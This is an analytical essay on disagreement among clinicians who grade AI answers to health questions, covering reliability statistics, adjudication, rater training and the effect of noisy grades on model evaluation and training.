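Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked graders to explain their differences. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as ADHD, psychosis and suicidal thoughts, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four AI models each answered 90 messages. Three psychiatrists then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them. The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, grading practice answers and discussing their differences.

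Agreement was still poor. The table gives the reliability of one psychiatrist's grade and the average grade that each psychiatrist gave.

| Quality | ICC for one rater | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
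| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

With all the qualities pooled, the reliability was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three.

The psychiatrists differed most over answers to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where grades were on average 0.60 points from the three psychiatrists' mean, and least over ADHD (0.46). Jafari and colleagues call this a "high-stakes paradox", because experts agreed least where mistakes matter most. The pattern is plausible, but the gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Comparing a category near the top of a list of ten with the one at the bottom also tends to exaggerate the difference.

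In interviews after the grading, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked of every answer, "could this hurt someone?" An answer that avoided harm could do well with A even if it offered little help. B cared most about whether the user would keep talking and seek treatment, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat. C stressed culture and circumstances, and thought advice suited to one community might be wrong for another.

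The widest gap was over boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains the limits of what an AI can do. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained that an answer could earn a high grade only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

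Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that no rubric could resolve, but their rubric may have caused part of it. Under the rubric, a 2 was for answers that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 was for answers that stated the AI's role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. An answer that recommended a professional, didn't overstep and never mentioned being an AI fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. The two could easily have agreed on whether the disclaimer was there, even if they disagreed about how much it mattered.

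The harm scores also cast doubt on the paper's account of C. In the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores rate the answers as safer than the others' scores do. Jafari and colleagues say the opposite, that C saw the answers as more harmful, and treat this as part of a consistent outlook. Either C thought the answers were safe but weak in other ways, which would be a coherent view but not the one the paper describes, or someone read the scale backwards.

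### What is left after allowing for strictness

Jafari and colleagues report the ICC for absolute agreement, which counts consistent differences in how strictly psychiatrists grade as error. If the same psychiatrists graded every answer to a question, those differences would not harm training like DeepSeek's, so the figures understate how useful the grades would be.

Differences in strictness also explain much of the study's Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for boundaries. Alpha can be negative simply because some raters give lower scores than others. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither would have ranked any answer above another. The researchers interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low, but the positive ICC of 0.09 also suggests that the psychiatrists didn't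 rank the answers in opposite orders.

A simple correction is to subtract each rater's average from that rater's grades, but the result depends on which average we use. Across all qualities, A averaged 4.19 and C 3.64. Subtracting these overall averages reduces the gap between A and C on boundaries from 1.69 to 1.14 points. It widens their gap on severity of harm from 0.41 to 0.96, because C was stricter than A on most qualities but more lenient on harm. Subtracting a separate average for each quality removes all these gaps by definition, leaving only differences in how the psychiatrists ranked the answers.

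Whether those differences matter is easier to see with two answers to one message and three invented physicians:

| Physician | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | After subtracting the physician's average | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 4 | +0.5 and −0.5 | Answer 1 |
| Strict | 3 | 2 | +0.5 and −0.5 | Answer 1 |
| Different priorities | 2 | 4 | −1 and +1 | Answer 2 |

The lenient and strict physicians differ by two points on both answers, but they agree once we subtract each physician's average grade or ask which answer is better. The last physician still disagrees with them either way. Both answers have an average grade of 3.33, so training on averages would reward them equally, although no physician thought they were equally good. A majority vote would choose Answer 1.

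C's differences from A and B on boundaries would mostly disappear if answers were compared with each other. C gave nearly every answer a 2, so two answers picked at random would both have received that grade about 85% of the time. C's scores would usually be tied, leaving A and B to decide. But this would also discard C's complaint that every answer should say it came from an AI. If none of the answers to a question says so, comparing them can't reward it.

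Comparing answers in pairs doesn't remove all disagreement, though. When physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study chose the better of two answers, any two physicians still chose differently about 30% of the time. Physicians in Kocaman and colleagues' study also compared answers directly, and they hardly agreed on which was more accurate. Differences in strictness can't explain much of this disagreement, so the physicians must have had different priorities, noticed different things or made random errors.

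### Preserving disagreement or averaging it

Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating differences between experts as noise. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and longer discussions might only have taught them to conform. Adjudication (settling a split by discussion or through another rater) would have required someone to give up a defensible view of care, and no test could show who was right.

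They also object that averaging grades is an unacknowledged policy choice. Strict rules about disclaimers may drive away people who have no other support, while lax rules may leave users unsure whether they are talking to a therapist. Averaging strict and lax grades produces a standard that nobody chose and that may not match any coherent approach to care.

Instead, they recommend that graders state their clinical outlook before they begin, so that developers can separate the grades by outlook. Developers would measure reliability for each quality and average the grades only for qualities with adequate reliability. Strong disagreement would make the system more cautious or trigger human review. A crisis line could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits its callers, but a general chatbot can't know who will write next.

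Averaging has more merit than the paper allows. Training favours the answer with the highest average grade, not an average of the three psychiatrists' answers. Even if an average grade of 3 matches nobody's opinion, the highest-scoring answer may be one that they all like. A warm reply that gives a crisis line number and briefly mentions that it comes from an AI could satisfy A, B and C. Averaging also limits how much one grader's private rule can influence the model.

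If an answer has a correct grade, averaging has a mathematical advantage too:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the raters − variance of their grades

Suppose the correct grade is 3 and three physicians give 5, 3 and 2. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 1, which average 1.67. Their average grade is 3.33, which has a squared error of 0.11. The difference between 1.67 and 0.11 is the variance of the grades. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average grade can never exceed the physicians' average squared error, whether they disagree because of fatigue or because they hold different principles. A particular physician may still do better than the average grade, as the second does here, but we rarely know in advance who that will be.

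This argument fails if there is no correct grade, and whether there is one depends on what the experts disagree about. Part of the psychiatrists' dispute is factual. B expects cold answers to make people leave, and researchers could test this by giving users different answers and counting how many later seek help. No such test would settle how much risk to accept to keep someone talking, because that is a question of values. There is a strong case for keeping separate grades on the question of values, but only a weak one on the factual question.

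The study is also too small to show that the outlooks explain the grades. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so we can't separate the effect of C's cultural orientation from that of C's personal habits. A second culturally oriented psychiatrist might not have insisted on a disclaimer. The psychiatrists described their outlooks after they finished grading, and people can find good reasons for grades they gave on instinct. None of them graded an answer twice, so some of their disagreement may have been random.

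Three people are also too few to show how common a view is. If one psychiatrist in a random sample of three insists on a disclaimer, the share of the whole profession who would do so could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The researchers present their result as an existence proof and say that others need to repeat it with more experts. Until then, it would be sensible to correct for each grader's strictness and average the corrected grades, keeping them separate only where a disagreement recurs when graders see the same answers again and several graders take each side.

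### When clinicians agree and are wrong

Preserving disagreement doesn't help when clinicians agree. In the 1980s, many cardiologists prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in patients who had survived a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains the reasoning. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes. Suppressing the extra beats should therefore have saved lives.

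The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received either encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, and 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that a follow-up trial of another drug also ended early, in 1992, because of higher mortality.

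The drugs did suppress the extra beats. A cardiologist who prescribed one could see the patient's heart tracing improve, but could not know whether a patient who later died would have survived without the drug. If a panel of cardiologists in 1986 had graded advice to take these drugs, many would probably have approved, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that the advice was good.

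The belief wasn't universal. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, especially in people with heart disease, and this was one reason for the trial. Confirming the doubts required a comparison with patients who didn't get the drugs, because asking more cardiologists could only have shown how common the doubts were.

Experts can share an error because they learn from the same sources. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an argument by the philosopher Holman that the pharmaceutical industry's financial interests influenced the belief in these drugs. If so, the cardiologists' opinions were not independent, and adding more of them would have added little information. When the errors of k raters have an average correlation of ρ, the raters are worth only this many independent ones:

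effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred to only 3.3. We can't estimate this correlation from the raters' grades alone, because a shared error looks the same as a shared correct judgment. Outcome bias also makes errors correlated, since knowing that a patient died pushes raters' judgments in the same direction.

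Correcting a shared error can produce another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that cardiologists applied the CAST result too widely, to patients with kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. Clinicians could write a rubric based on the new consensus as confidently as one based on the old, and it could still be wrong for some patients.

### Errors that most physicians miss

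Physicians can also overlook the same mistakes in AI answers. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of these, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

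epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. A majority vote would therefore have let all four through. If each physician independently misses an error two thirds of the time, a majority of three misses it 74% of the time and a majority of five 79% of the time. Voting helps only when most voters are right. Flagging a draft whenever any of three physicians objects would miss only 30% of the errors, but it would also multiply the false alarms.

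The physicians were answering patients rather than grading the drafts, so they may have read less carefully than a paid grader would. Careful review catches many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in one set of notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all AI drafts in hospital pilots needed editing before clinicians could send them. But a physician can improve a draft's wording without noticing that its advice is wrong.

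*For the record* suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something absent. A reply to the parent of a feverish baby might explain clearly and kindly how to keep the baby comfortable, but never ask how old the baby is. Several physicians could read it, find nothing wrong and give it the same high grade. Lyu and colleagues had physicians approve rubrics drafted by a language model, and the same thing could happen with that method. If the draft has no criterion for asking the baby's age and nobody notices, everyone who later uses the rubric will overlook the question too, and their grades will agree.

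## What raises agreement, and what it costs

A developer can raise agreement by removing clinicians' mistakes, by asking an easier question or by leaving dissent out of the results. Kappa goes up in every case, so the developer can't tell from kappa alone what has changed. A better test is to give the same answers and written instructions to clinicians who took no part in the first round. These clinicians will reproduce the grades more often than they would have before if the change removed mistakes, but not if it only hid dissent.

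### More graders for each answer

Averaging several grades reduces random error, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this improves reliability. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how AI models behaved from day to day as delusions grew worse. Reliability was 0.37 for one rater and 0.70 for the average of four on emotional support, and 0.59 and 0.85 on recommendations. The higher figures follow from the lower ones by the formula, which assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated, so they don't test that assumption.

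With pass-or-fail grades, the question is how many votes it takes to be sure. Forster and colleagues calculated this for reviewers of average accuracy, on cases where medical care had caused harm nearly half the time:

| Reviewers per case | Votes needed for a 50% chance of real harm | Votes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Not possible |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 |
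| 15 | 6 | 8 |

Identifying rare harms reliably takes far more votes. If only 2% of answers were harmful, three unanimous votes of "harmful" from the same reviewers would mean only a 52% chance that the answer was harmful.

A developer who wants a majority verdict from three graders can save money by asking two first and adding a third only when they disagree. The verdicts are the same, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. If pairs disagree on 22% of answers, as in HealthBench, this takes 2.22 grades per answer instead of three. But the developer no longer learns how often a third grader would have dissented when the first two agreed.

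A majority verdict can also hide how much the graders disagreed. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians classified 79 AI answers and agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.57, but a model judge agreed with their majority verdict at a kappa of 0.91.

### Training the graders

Training can remove disagreement that comes from different definitions. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes retina specialists who graded photographs of diabetic patients' eyes. Under the protocol, certain fatty deposits counted as a reason for referral if they lay within one disc diameter of the centre of the retina. Some specialists were using two disc diameters, and stating the correct distance resolved the disagreement.

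Few studies report agreement both before and after training. In the São Paulo audit, agreement rose as staff kept meeting, but the audit had no comparison group. The three psychiatrists who graded mental health answers still agreed poorly after 90 minutes of calibration.

Training also takes a lot of time. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* describes a review in which 67 doctors were given written guidance, a structured form and a day's training each. The training alone took 67 days of doctors' time. One study that Griffey and colleagues hold up as an example added a half-day session after the first month, repeated such sessions often, and kept an updated list of questions and answers.

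The written list may be the most useful part, because a new grader can read it. Graders who only talk to their trainer may learn the trainer's preferences, and then they will agree with one another but not with graders who had a different trainer.

### Choosing who grades

The evidence is weak that matching graders to answers by specialty, such as having paediatricians grade answers about babies, raises agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect when physicians graded cases in their own specialty, but they could easily have missed a real one because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

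Past performance may be a better guide than specialty for choosing reviewers. Forster and colleagues' reviewers caught between an estimated 6% and 93% of true adverse events, though the one who caught 93% also flagged 39% of the other cases. One of the better reviewers caught 83% and wrongly flagged 6% of the other cases. Two reviewers with that record would reach a kappa of about 0.61 on the same cases, compared with 0.23 for two average reviewers.

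The researchers had no answer key, so they inferred the true events from how the 30 reviewers voted. Choosing raters by that standard favours people who think like the majority. It would be safer to choose them by whether they find errors deliberately planted in the answers.

A narrower panel can also leave out people whose judgment matters. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of US research on record review, reports that nurses and physicians who read the same records agreed on the quality of care only slightly more often than they would by chance. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), two critical care clinicians and two people without medical training scored two AI triage tools on qualities such as clarity and trust. The two groups' scores hardly correlated (0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other).

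This is partly because the clinicians gave one tool nearly full marks, which left little variation to correlate. But they also rated users' trust in the other tool almost a point higher on a six-point scale than the non-clinicians did. Clinicians could agree perfectly about tone and still misjudge how parents will react to it.

### Yes-or-no questions

A grader with a five-point scale has to decide where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. A yes-or-no question removes most of those boundaries, but it also discards information. If two physicians' overall impressions of a set of answers have a correlation of 0.5, and each physician passes the half they rate higher, the kappa between their verdicts is only 0.33, assuming their impressions follow a bell curve.

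*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) shows that raters can agree often and still have low reliability. Raters scored consultations on 14 graded items and seven yes-or-no safety items. The median reliability of a single rater was 0.45 for the graded items and 0.19 for the yes-or-no items. Pairs of raters agreed 83% to 100% of the time on whether the follow-up was appropriate, yet reliability for that item was 0.33. Nearly every answer to some of the yes-or-no items was yes, and so little variation between consultations lowers reliability even when raters agree.

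Tests of practical skills don't consistently favour checklists either. In *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, two experts assessed surgical trainees. The reliability of the experts' average score was 0.58 with a task checklist and 0.82 with a global scale. In *Ready to run the wards?*, which tested 24 medical students, assessors' checklist scores correlated better than their global ratings for physical examination (0.57 against 0.44) but worse for taking a patient's history (0.34 against 0.45).

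Given these mixed results, the American nurses' kappa of 0.80 was probably due more to the precise definitions of their indicators than to the yes-or-no format.

Researchers can also loosen the definition of agreement instead of making the question easier. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five clinical experts ranked six AI answers to each question, and two experts counted as agreeing on an answer if their ranks for it were no more than one place apart. Most kappas under this rule fell between 0.61 and 0.80. An expert who ranks an answer first counts as agreeing with one who ranks it second, so these kappas don't show whether the experts would choose the same best answer.

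### Two answers side by side

Having clinicians compare two answers removes the effect of some graders being stricter than others, but how much this helps depends on how much of their disagreement came from strictness. In the British reviews of hospital deaths, consistent differences in reviewers' strictness accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings, and removing them would raise the reliability of a single review only from 0.27 to 0.32. In HealthBench, strictness accounted for just 2.4%. Seeing the answers together might also make graders more consistent, but testing this properly would require the same clinicians to both score and compare the same answers.

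Agreement on comparisons is harder to interpret when graders decline to choose. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians judged which of two patient simulators was more realistic in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, called 22 scenarios "comparable", mostly ones outside gastroenterology. Kappa was −0.06 overall, but agreement rose sharply when the researchers kept only the 19 scenarios on which the gastroenterologist had a preference. The researchers plausibly attribute the disagreement to limited expertise, but a grader can also answer "comparable" because the two simulators seem equally realistic, and dropping those scenarios guarantees fewer disagreements.

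Comparisons also can't show that every answer is bad, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, so clinicians need to rank the answers in groups or compare only some of the pairs.

### Filling in missing facts

Physicians in HealthBench disagreed about twice as often when a message left out information that could have settled the uncertainty, but this result comes from comparing different messages. To measure how much adding the missing information raises agreement, researchers would need to add it to the same messages and have clinicians grade them again.

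Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) simply dropped such messages when building *AcuityBench*, a test of whether AI models recognize how urgently someone needs care. Before emergency physicians labelled the cases, they removed 76 conversations, eight because they weren't in English and the rest because they contained too little information, including one that read only "infant crying 2 hours".

That makes sense for a test that needs a correct level of urgency. But parents do write messages that leave out the baby's age, and a good reply asks for it. A developer who removes all these messages gets better agreement, but the model gets less practice at asking. It would be better to keep two versions of the message, one with the age and one without. Clinicians can grade the model's advice on the first and check whether it asked for the age on the second.

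### Why discussion flatters a pair

Letting graders talk to each other raises agreement most. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues (2016) had three Canadian physicians review 369 cases in which patients reported problems after leaving hospital. At least two physicians independently judged whether medical care had caused each problem. Kappa for the three pairs of physicians was 0.14, 0.30 and 0.33, even though the question was yes-or-no.

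The physicians then discussed their disagreements and rated the cases again. Kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.76. On a six-point version of the question, they still disagreed on 30 cases, which went to a third physician. In the Mexican hospital study by Gutierrez-Mendoza and colleagues, agreement rose from 30 of 35 records to all 35 after a joint review.

These figures show that people who discuss a case tend to end up with the same opinion, but not whether another pair would have reached it too. Hofer and colleagues (2000) tested this with 13 physicians, who made 741 reviews of 95 hospital records. The physicians rated each record independently, discussed it in pairs and rated it again. The researchers then compared ratings within pairs and between physicians from different pairs.

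For judgments of the quality of care, reliability rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between pairs. For judgments of whether care had caused the harm, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs and from 0.36 to 0.40 between pairs.

Subtracting the between-pair figure from the within-pair figure gives the share of variation that two partners had in common with each other but not with anyone else:

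| Rating | Common to all reviewers | Common to the pair only | Individual to each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm, before discussion | 36% | 10% | 54% |
| Cause of harm, after | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| Quality of care, before discussion | 14% | 21% | 65% |
| Quality of care, after | 17% | 41% | 42% |

Discussion mostly replaced each doctor's individual opinion with one shared by the pair. For example, two doctors might disagree about whether "young babies with a fever can become ill quickly" tells the parent to go to hospital, then decide after talking that it does. Another pair might discuss the same question and decide that it doesn't. The doctors within each pair now agree, but the grade still depends on which pair assessed the answer.

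The partners agreed more with each other than with outsiders even before they discussed a record, probably because they had learned each other's habits from earlier records. This weakens the case for working in pairs. Based on the table's figures, averaging two quality ratings from physicians who had never worked together would give a reliability of about 0.25. Averaging a pair's ratings after discussion would give about 0.22, and the discussion takes extra time.

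A Dutch study of hospital records found much the same. *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2009) reports a kappa of 0.64 between the two physicians in a pair, across 4,272 records. When a separate pair reviewed 119 records, the kappa between the pairs was only 0.25. The confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The researchers concluded that two physicians who settle their differences by consensus are no more reliable than one.

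The evidence on discussion is mixed. *Adverse events in prehospital emergency care* cites a study by Patterson and colleagues in which group consensus was more reliable than independent review. Discussion should help much more when one reviewer has overlooked something, such as a blood result on the next page, than when reviewers have read the same facts but hold different standards. Discussion also generally brings grant reviewers' scores closer together, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, but some studies estimate that it changes whether a proposal gets funded only 10% to 13% of the time.

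### Adjudication

Adjudication is most convincing when experts can point to visible evidence. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 usable eye photographs, then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, the individual specialists had caught 74% to 82% of cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had caught 88%, leaving 12% that were identified only through adjudication.

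The researchers also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three ophthalmologists. The most common reason for a difference, in 36% of cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Specialists can check for one themselves once a colleague points it out, so this discussion probably did remove error. But the specialists were measured against a standard they had set themselves. No second panel repeated the process, though the researchers say that comparing two panels would be a useful next step.

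Adjudicating every photograph would have cost too much, so the team adjudicated only 3,737 for developing the system, equal to 0.22% of the size of its training set. The team used these to choose the system's settings rather than to train it directly.

Errors in text can be harder to pinpoint. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Their first annotators were medical professionals, students and AI researchers, who marked factual errors section by section. Among the 1,741 sections that made a claim, there were only six in which every annotator found an error.

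The researchers then had GPT-5 search for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that the annotators had passed. Adjudicators reviewed these, along with 402 sections on which the annotators had disagreed and 43 others. According to the medical experts' verdicts, a typical annotator had caught only 21% of the errors. Using a model to find possible errors can therefore expose mistakes that a whole panel missed, which averaging the panel's ratings or taking a vote cannot do.

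The adjudicators' agreement with each other was barely above chance, though. Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections and agreed on 81% of them (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05), but both called nearly everything an error, so random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched about 80% of the time. They had also read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5, which may have persuaded them. The 21% therefore depends partly on who adjudicated.

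A finished answer key usually doesn't show where experts disagreed. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts agreed from the start on 326 of 500 items about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Adjudication settled 143 more, and the researchers excluded the remaining 31. About three in ten answers in the final key therefore rest on an adjudicator's decision, and a model that gives the overruled expert's answer to one of those items is marked wrong.

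Adjudicating only the largest disagreements takes less of clinicians' time. Heerschap and colleagues adjudicated clinicians' ratings only if they were at least three points apart on the six-point scale, which was true of 21 out of 1,040, and averaged the rest. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes physicians reviewing only the labels on which a benchmark's original answer and a model's recalculation differed most. This misses errors that the original answer and the model share. The researchers published the labels from before and after adjudication, which takes almost no extra work and lets others see what the physicians changed.

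### Setting borderline answers aside

Agreement always rises when researchers remove the cases that graders disagreed about. If five graders tossed coins to decide whether each answer passes, they would be unanimous on about 6% of answers, and a developer who kept only those would have perfect agreement.

In a study by Linzmayer and colleagues, five emergency physicians labelled each of 667 cases on a four-level scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55 overall. The researchers set aside 217 cases with substantial disagreement, and alpha was 0.86 for the 450 they kept and 0.04 for the rest. Since they used the same ratings to choose the cases and to calculate alpha, the 0.86 probably overstates how well five new physicians would agree on those 450 cases.

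The cut-off also left some important disagreements in the "consensus" group. The researchers' formula counts a case as ambiguous only if at least two physicians are two or more levels apart. A case therefore counts as consensus even if three physicians would send the patient to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and two would send the patient to the emergency department now. But for a feverish ten-week-old, the main question is whether the baby needs care now or can wait until tomorrow.

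Setting ambiguous cases aside also changes what a model trains on. The researchers judged 37% of the messages from Reddit ambiguous, compared with 27% of the HealthBench conversations that the physicians labelled. A developer who trained only on the agreed cases would therefore lose a larger share of the Reddit messages, which patients wrote themselves. Linzmayer and colleagues avoid much of this loss by keeping the ambiguous cases as a separate test, with a record of how the physicians' opinions varied.

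### A protocol for the feverish baby

Suppose the model writes 16 replies to the parent of the feverish ten-week-old. The protocol below separates urgency from tone, because a guideline can settle only urgency. The times are assumptions, including the two minutes to check a reply for urgency.

| Step | Who does it | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|
| Write the missing facts, four yes-or-no criteria and a short manual | Two clinicians, 60 minutes each | 120 minutes |
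| Practise on eight replies to a different message and add any new rules to the manual | Three graders, 45 minutes each | 135 minutes |
| Mark all 16 replies for urgency, without discussion | Two of the graders | 64 minutes |
| Mark the replies on which they split, say six | The third grader | 12 minutes |
| Rank the replies that pass, say ten, by tone | All three graders, 20 minutes each | 60 minutes |
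| Check possible errors flagged by a model | One further clinician | 45 minutes |
| Mark all 16 again for urgency, using only the manual | Two new clinicians, 42 minutes each | 84 minutes |
| Mark all 16 again after four weeks | One of the original graders | 32 minutes |
| **Total** | | **552 minutes, or 9.2 hours** |

The missing facts include which country's guideline applies and whether the baby has just had a vaccination. The four criteria are that the reply tells the parent to have the baby assessed in person, says to do so within two hours, avoids any suggestion that waiting is safe, and says what to do if the baby gets worse. The manual explains how to score ambiguous wordings, such as "tonight".

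A reply that fails on urgency gets the lowest score, however kind it is. The developer should state that this is a value judgment. The replies that pass are then ranked by tone. Several parents should rank them too, which takes no clinician time. If parents and clinicians prefer different replies, the developer should keep both rankings and decide openly which to use. The developer keeps every original vote on file, including those that the third rater or the additional clinician overruled.

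One clinician could grade the 16 replies once in 52 minutes, so the full protocol takes more than ten times as long. Much of that time is spent on work that is done only once. For 50 messages that the same manual covers, the total would be about 157 hours, or 12 minutes per reply for 800 replies.

The last two steps are checks and don't improve any of the grades. Bringing in new clinicians tests whether the manual works for people who never met the original graders, and repeat marking measures how often graders disagree with their own earlier verdicts. If money is short, it would be better to run both checks on a sample of replies than to drop them.

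## What unreliable grades do to model evaluation and training

Physicians in HealthBench disagreed on about 22.5% of answers, the rate expected if two clinicians each gave the wrong pass-or-fail grade 13% of the time, independently. Grades with that error rate are unreliable for any one answer, but they can still show which of two models is better, and a model can still learn from them. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm, even when they are few, because a model in training can learn the pattern.

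### Ranking two models

Suppose 80% of model A's answers and 74% of model B's are acceptable. If clinicians pass 87% of the acceptable answers and 13% of the unacceptable ones, they pass 72.2% of A's answers (0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.13) and 67.8% of B's. The gap between the models shrinks from 6 percentage points to 4.4.

With 20 answers from each model and one grade per answer, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 14 points, so model A comes out ahead only about 62% of the time. With 1,000 answers from each model, chance moves the gap by about 2 points, and A comes out ahead about 98.5% of the time. Perfect grades would only raise this to 99.9%. Averaging over many answers is how the medical students who graded answers about hospital stays could rank 28 systems consistently, even though kappa for individual grades was only 0.347.

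Grading more answers averages out only the errors that vary from answer to answer. In HealthBench, the share of answers that a physician passed had a standard deviation of about 7 points across physicians. If one physician grades all of A's answers and another grades all of B's, the difference in their strictness has a standard deviation of about 9 points, twice the gap we want to measure. A then scores higher only 68% of the time, and grading a million answers instead of a thousand wouldn't help. With ten physicians for each model, A scores higher 89% of the time. Giving every physician a mixture of both models' answers, without saying which model wrote each one, is better.

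Rankings are also unreliable when they depend on rare dangerous answers. In the earlier example, physicians flagged 6.5% of the answers from a model that gave harmful answers 2% of the time, and 5.75% from one that did so 1% of the time. If they graded 1,000 answers from each, the safer model would get fewer flags only 76% of the time. They would have to grade about 9,600 answers from each model to raise that to 98.5%.

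Even that assumes physicians wrongly flag both models' harmless answers equally often. If the safer model has a blunter style, and physicians wrongly flag 6% of its harmless answers instead of 5%, they flag 6.7% of its answers in total. It then looks more dangerous than the other model, and grading more answers will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### The most a model judge can score

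Clinicians' errors limit how often a model judge can agree with their grades. If they make random errors on 13% of answers, even a flawless judge will match only 87% of their grades.

The limit is lower if clinicians instead divide evenly into two firm camps on 45% of cases and agree on the rest. Two clinicians again disagree on 22.5% of cases, but a judge can match at most half of the clinicians on each divided case. The limit is therefore 77.5%, the same as the rate at which two clinicians agree.

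Borgohain and Mariathas note that HealthBench reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, its automatic grader, measured against physicians' grades. Physicians passed 77% of cases. If their errors were random, two physicians compared with each other would have a macro-F1 of about 0.68, and a flawless judge would reach only about 0.78. GPT-4.1's score may therefore be much closer to the maximum achievable score than it appears.

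A judge can beat the limit only by luck or by learning the habits of the physicians in the test. Comparing the judge with the majority vote of three physicians raises the limit. If errors are random, a flawless judge agrees with that majority on 95% of cases. On cases where physicians as a whole are evenly divided, the majority depends on which three voted, so the limit is still 50%.

### How random error weakens the reward

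To see what random error does to training, suppose each clinician independently flips the correct grade with probability e. Two clinicians agree if neither flips it or both do:

chance of agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

A split rate of 22.5% means that 2e(1 − e) = 0.225, so e is about 0.13. A good answer then passes with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the expected gap between their grades is:

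(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With perfect grades the gap would be 1. Here it is 0.74, or 26% smaller. If e reached 0.5, the gap would be zero and the grades would contain no information.

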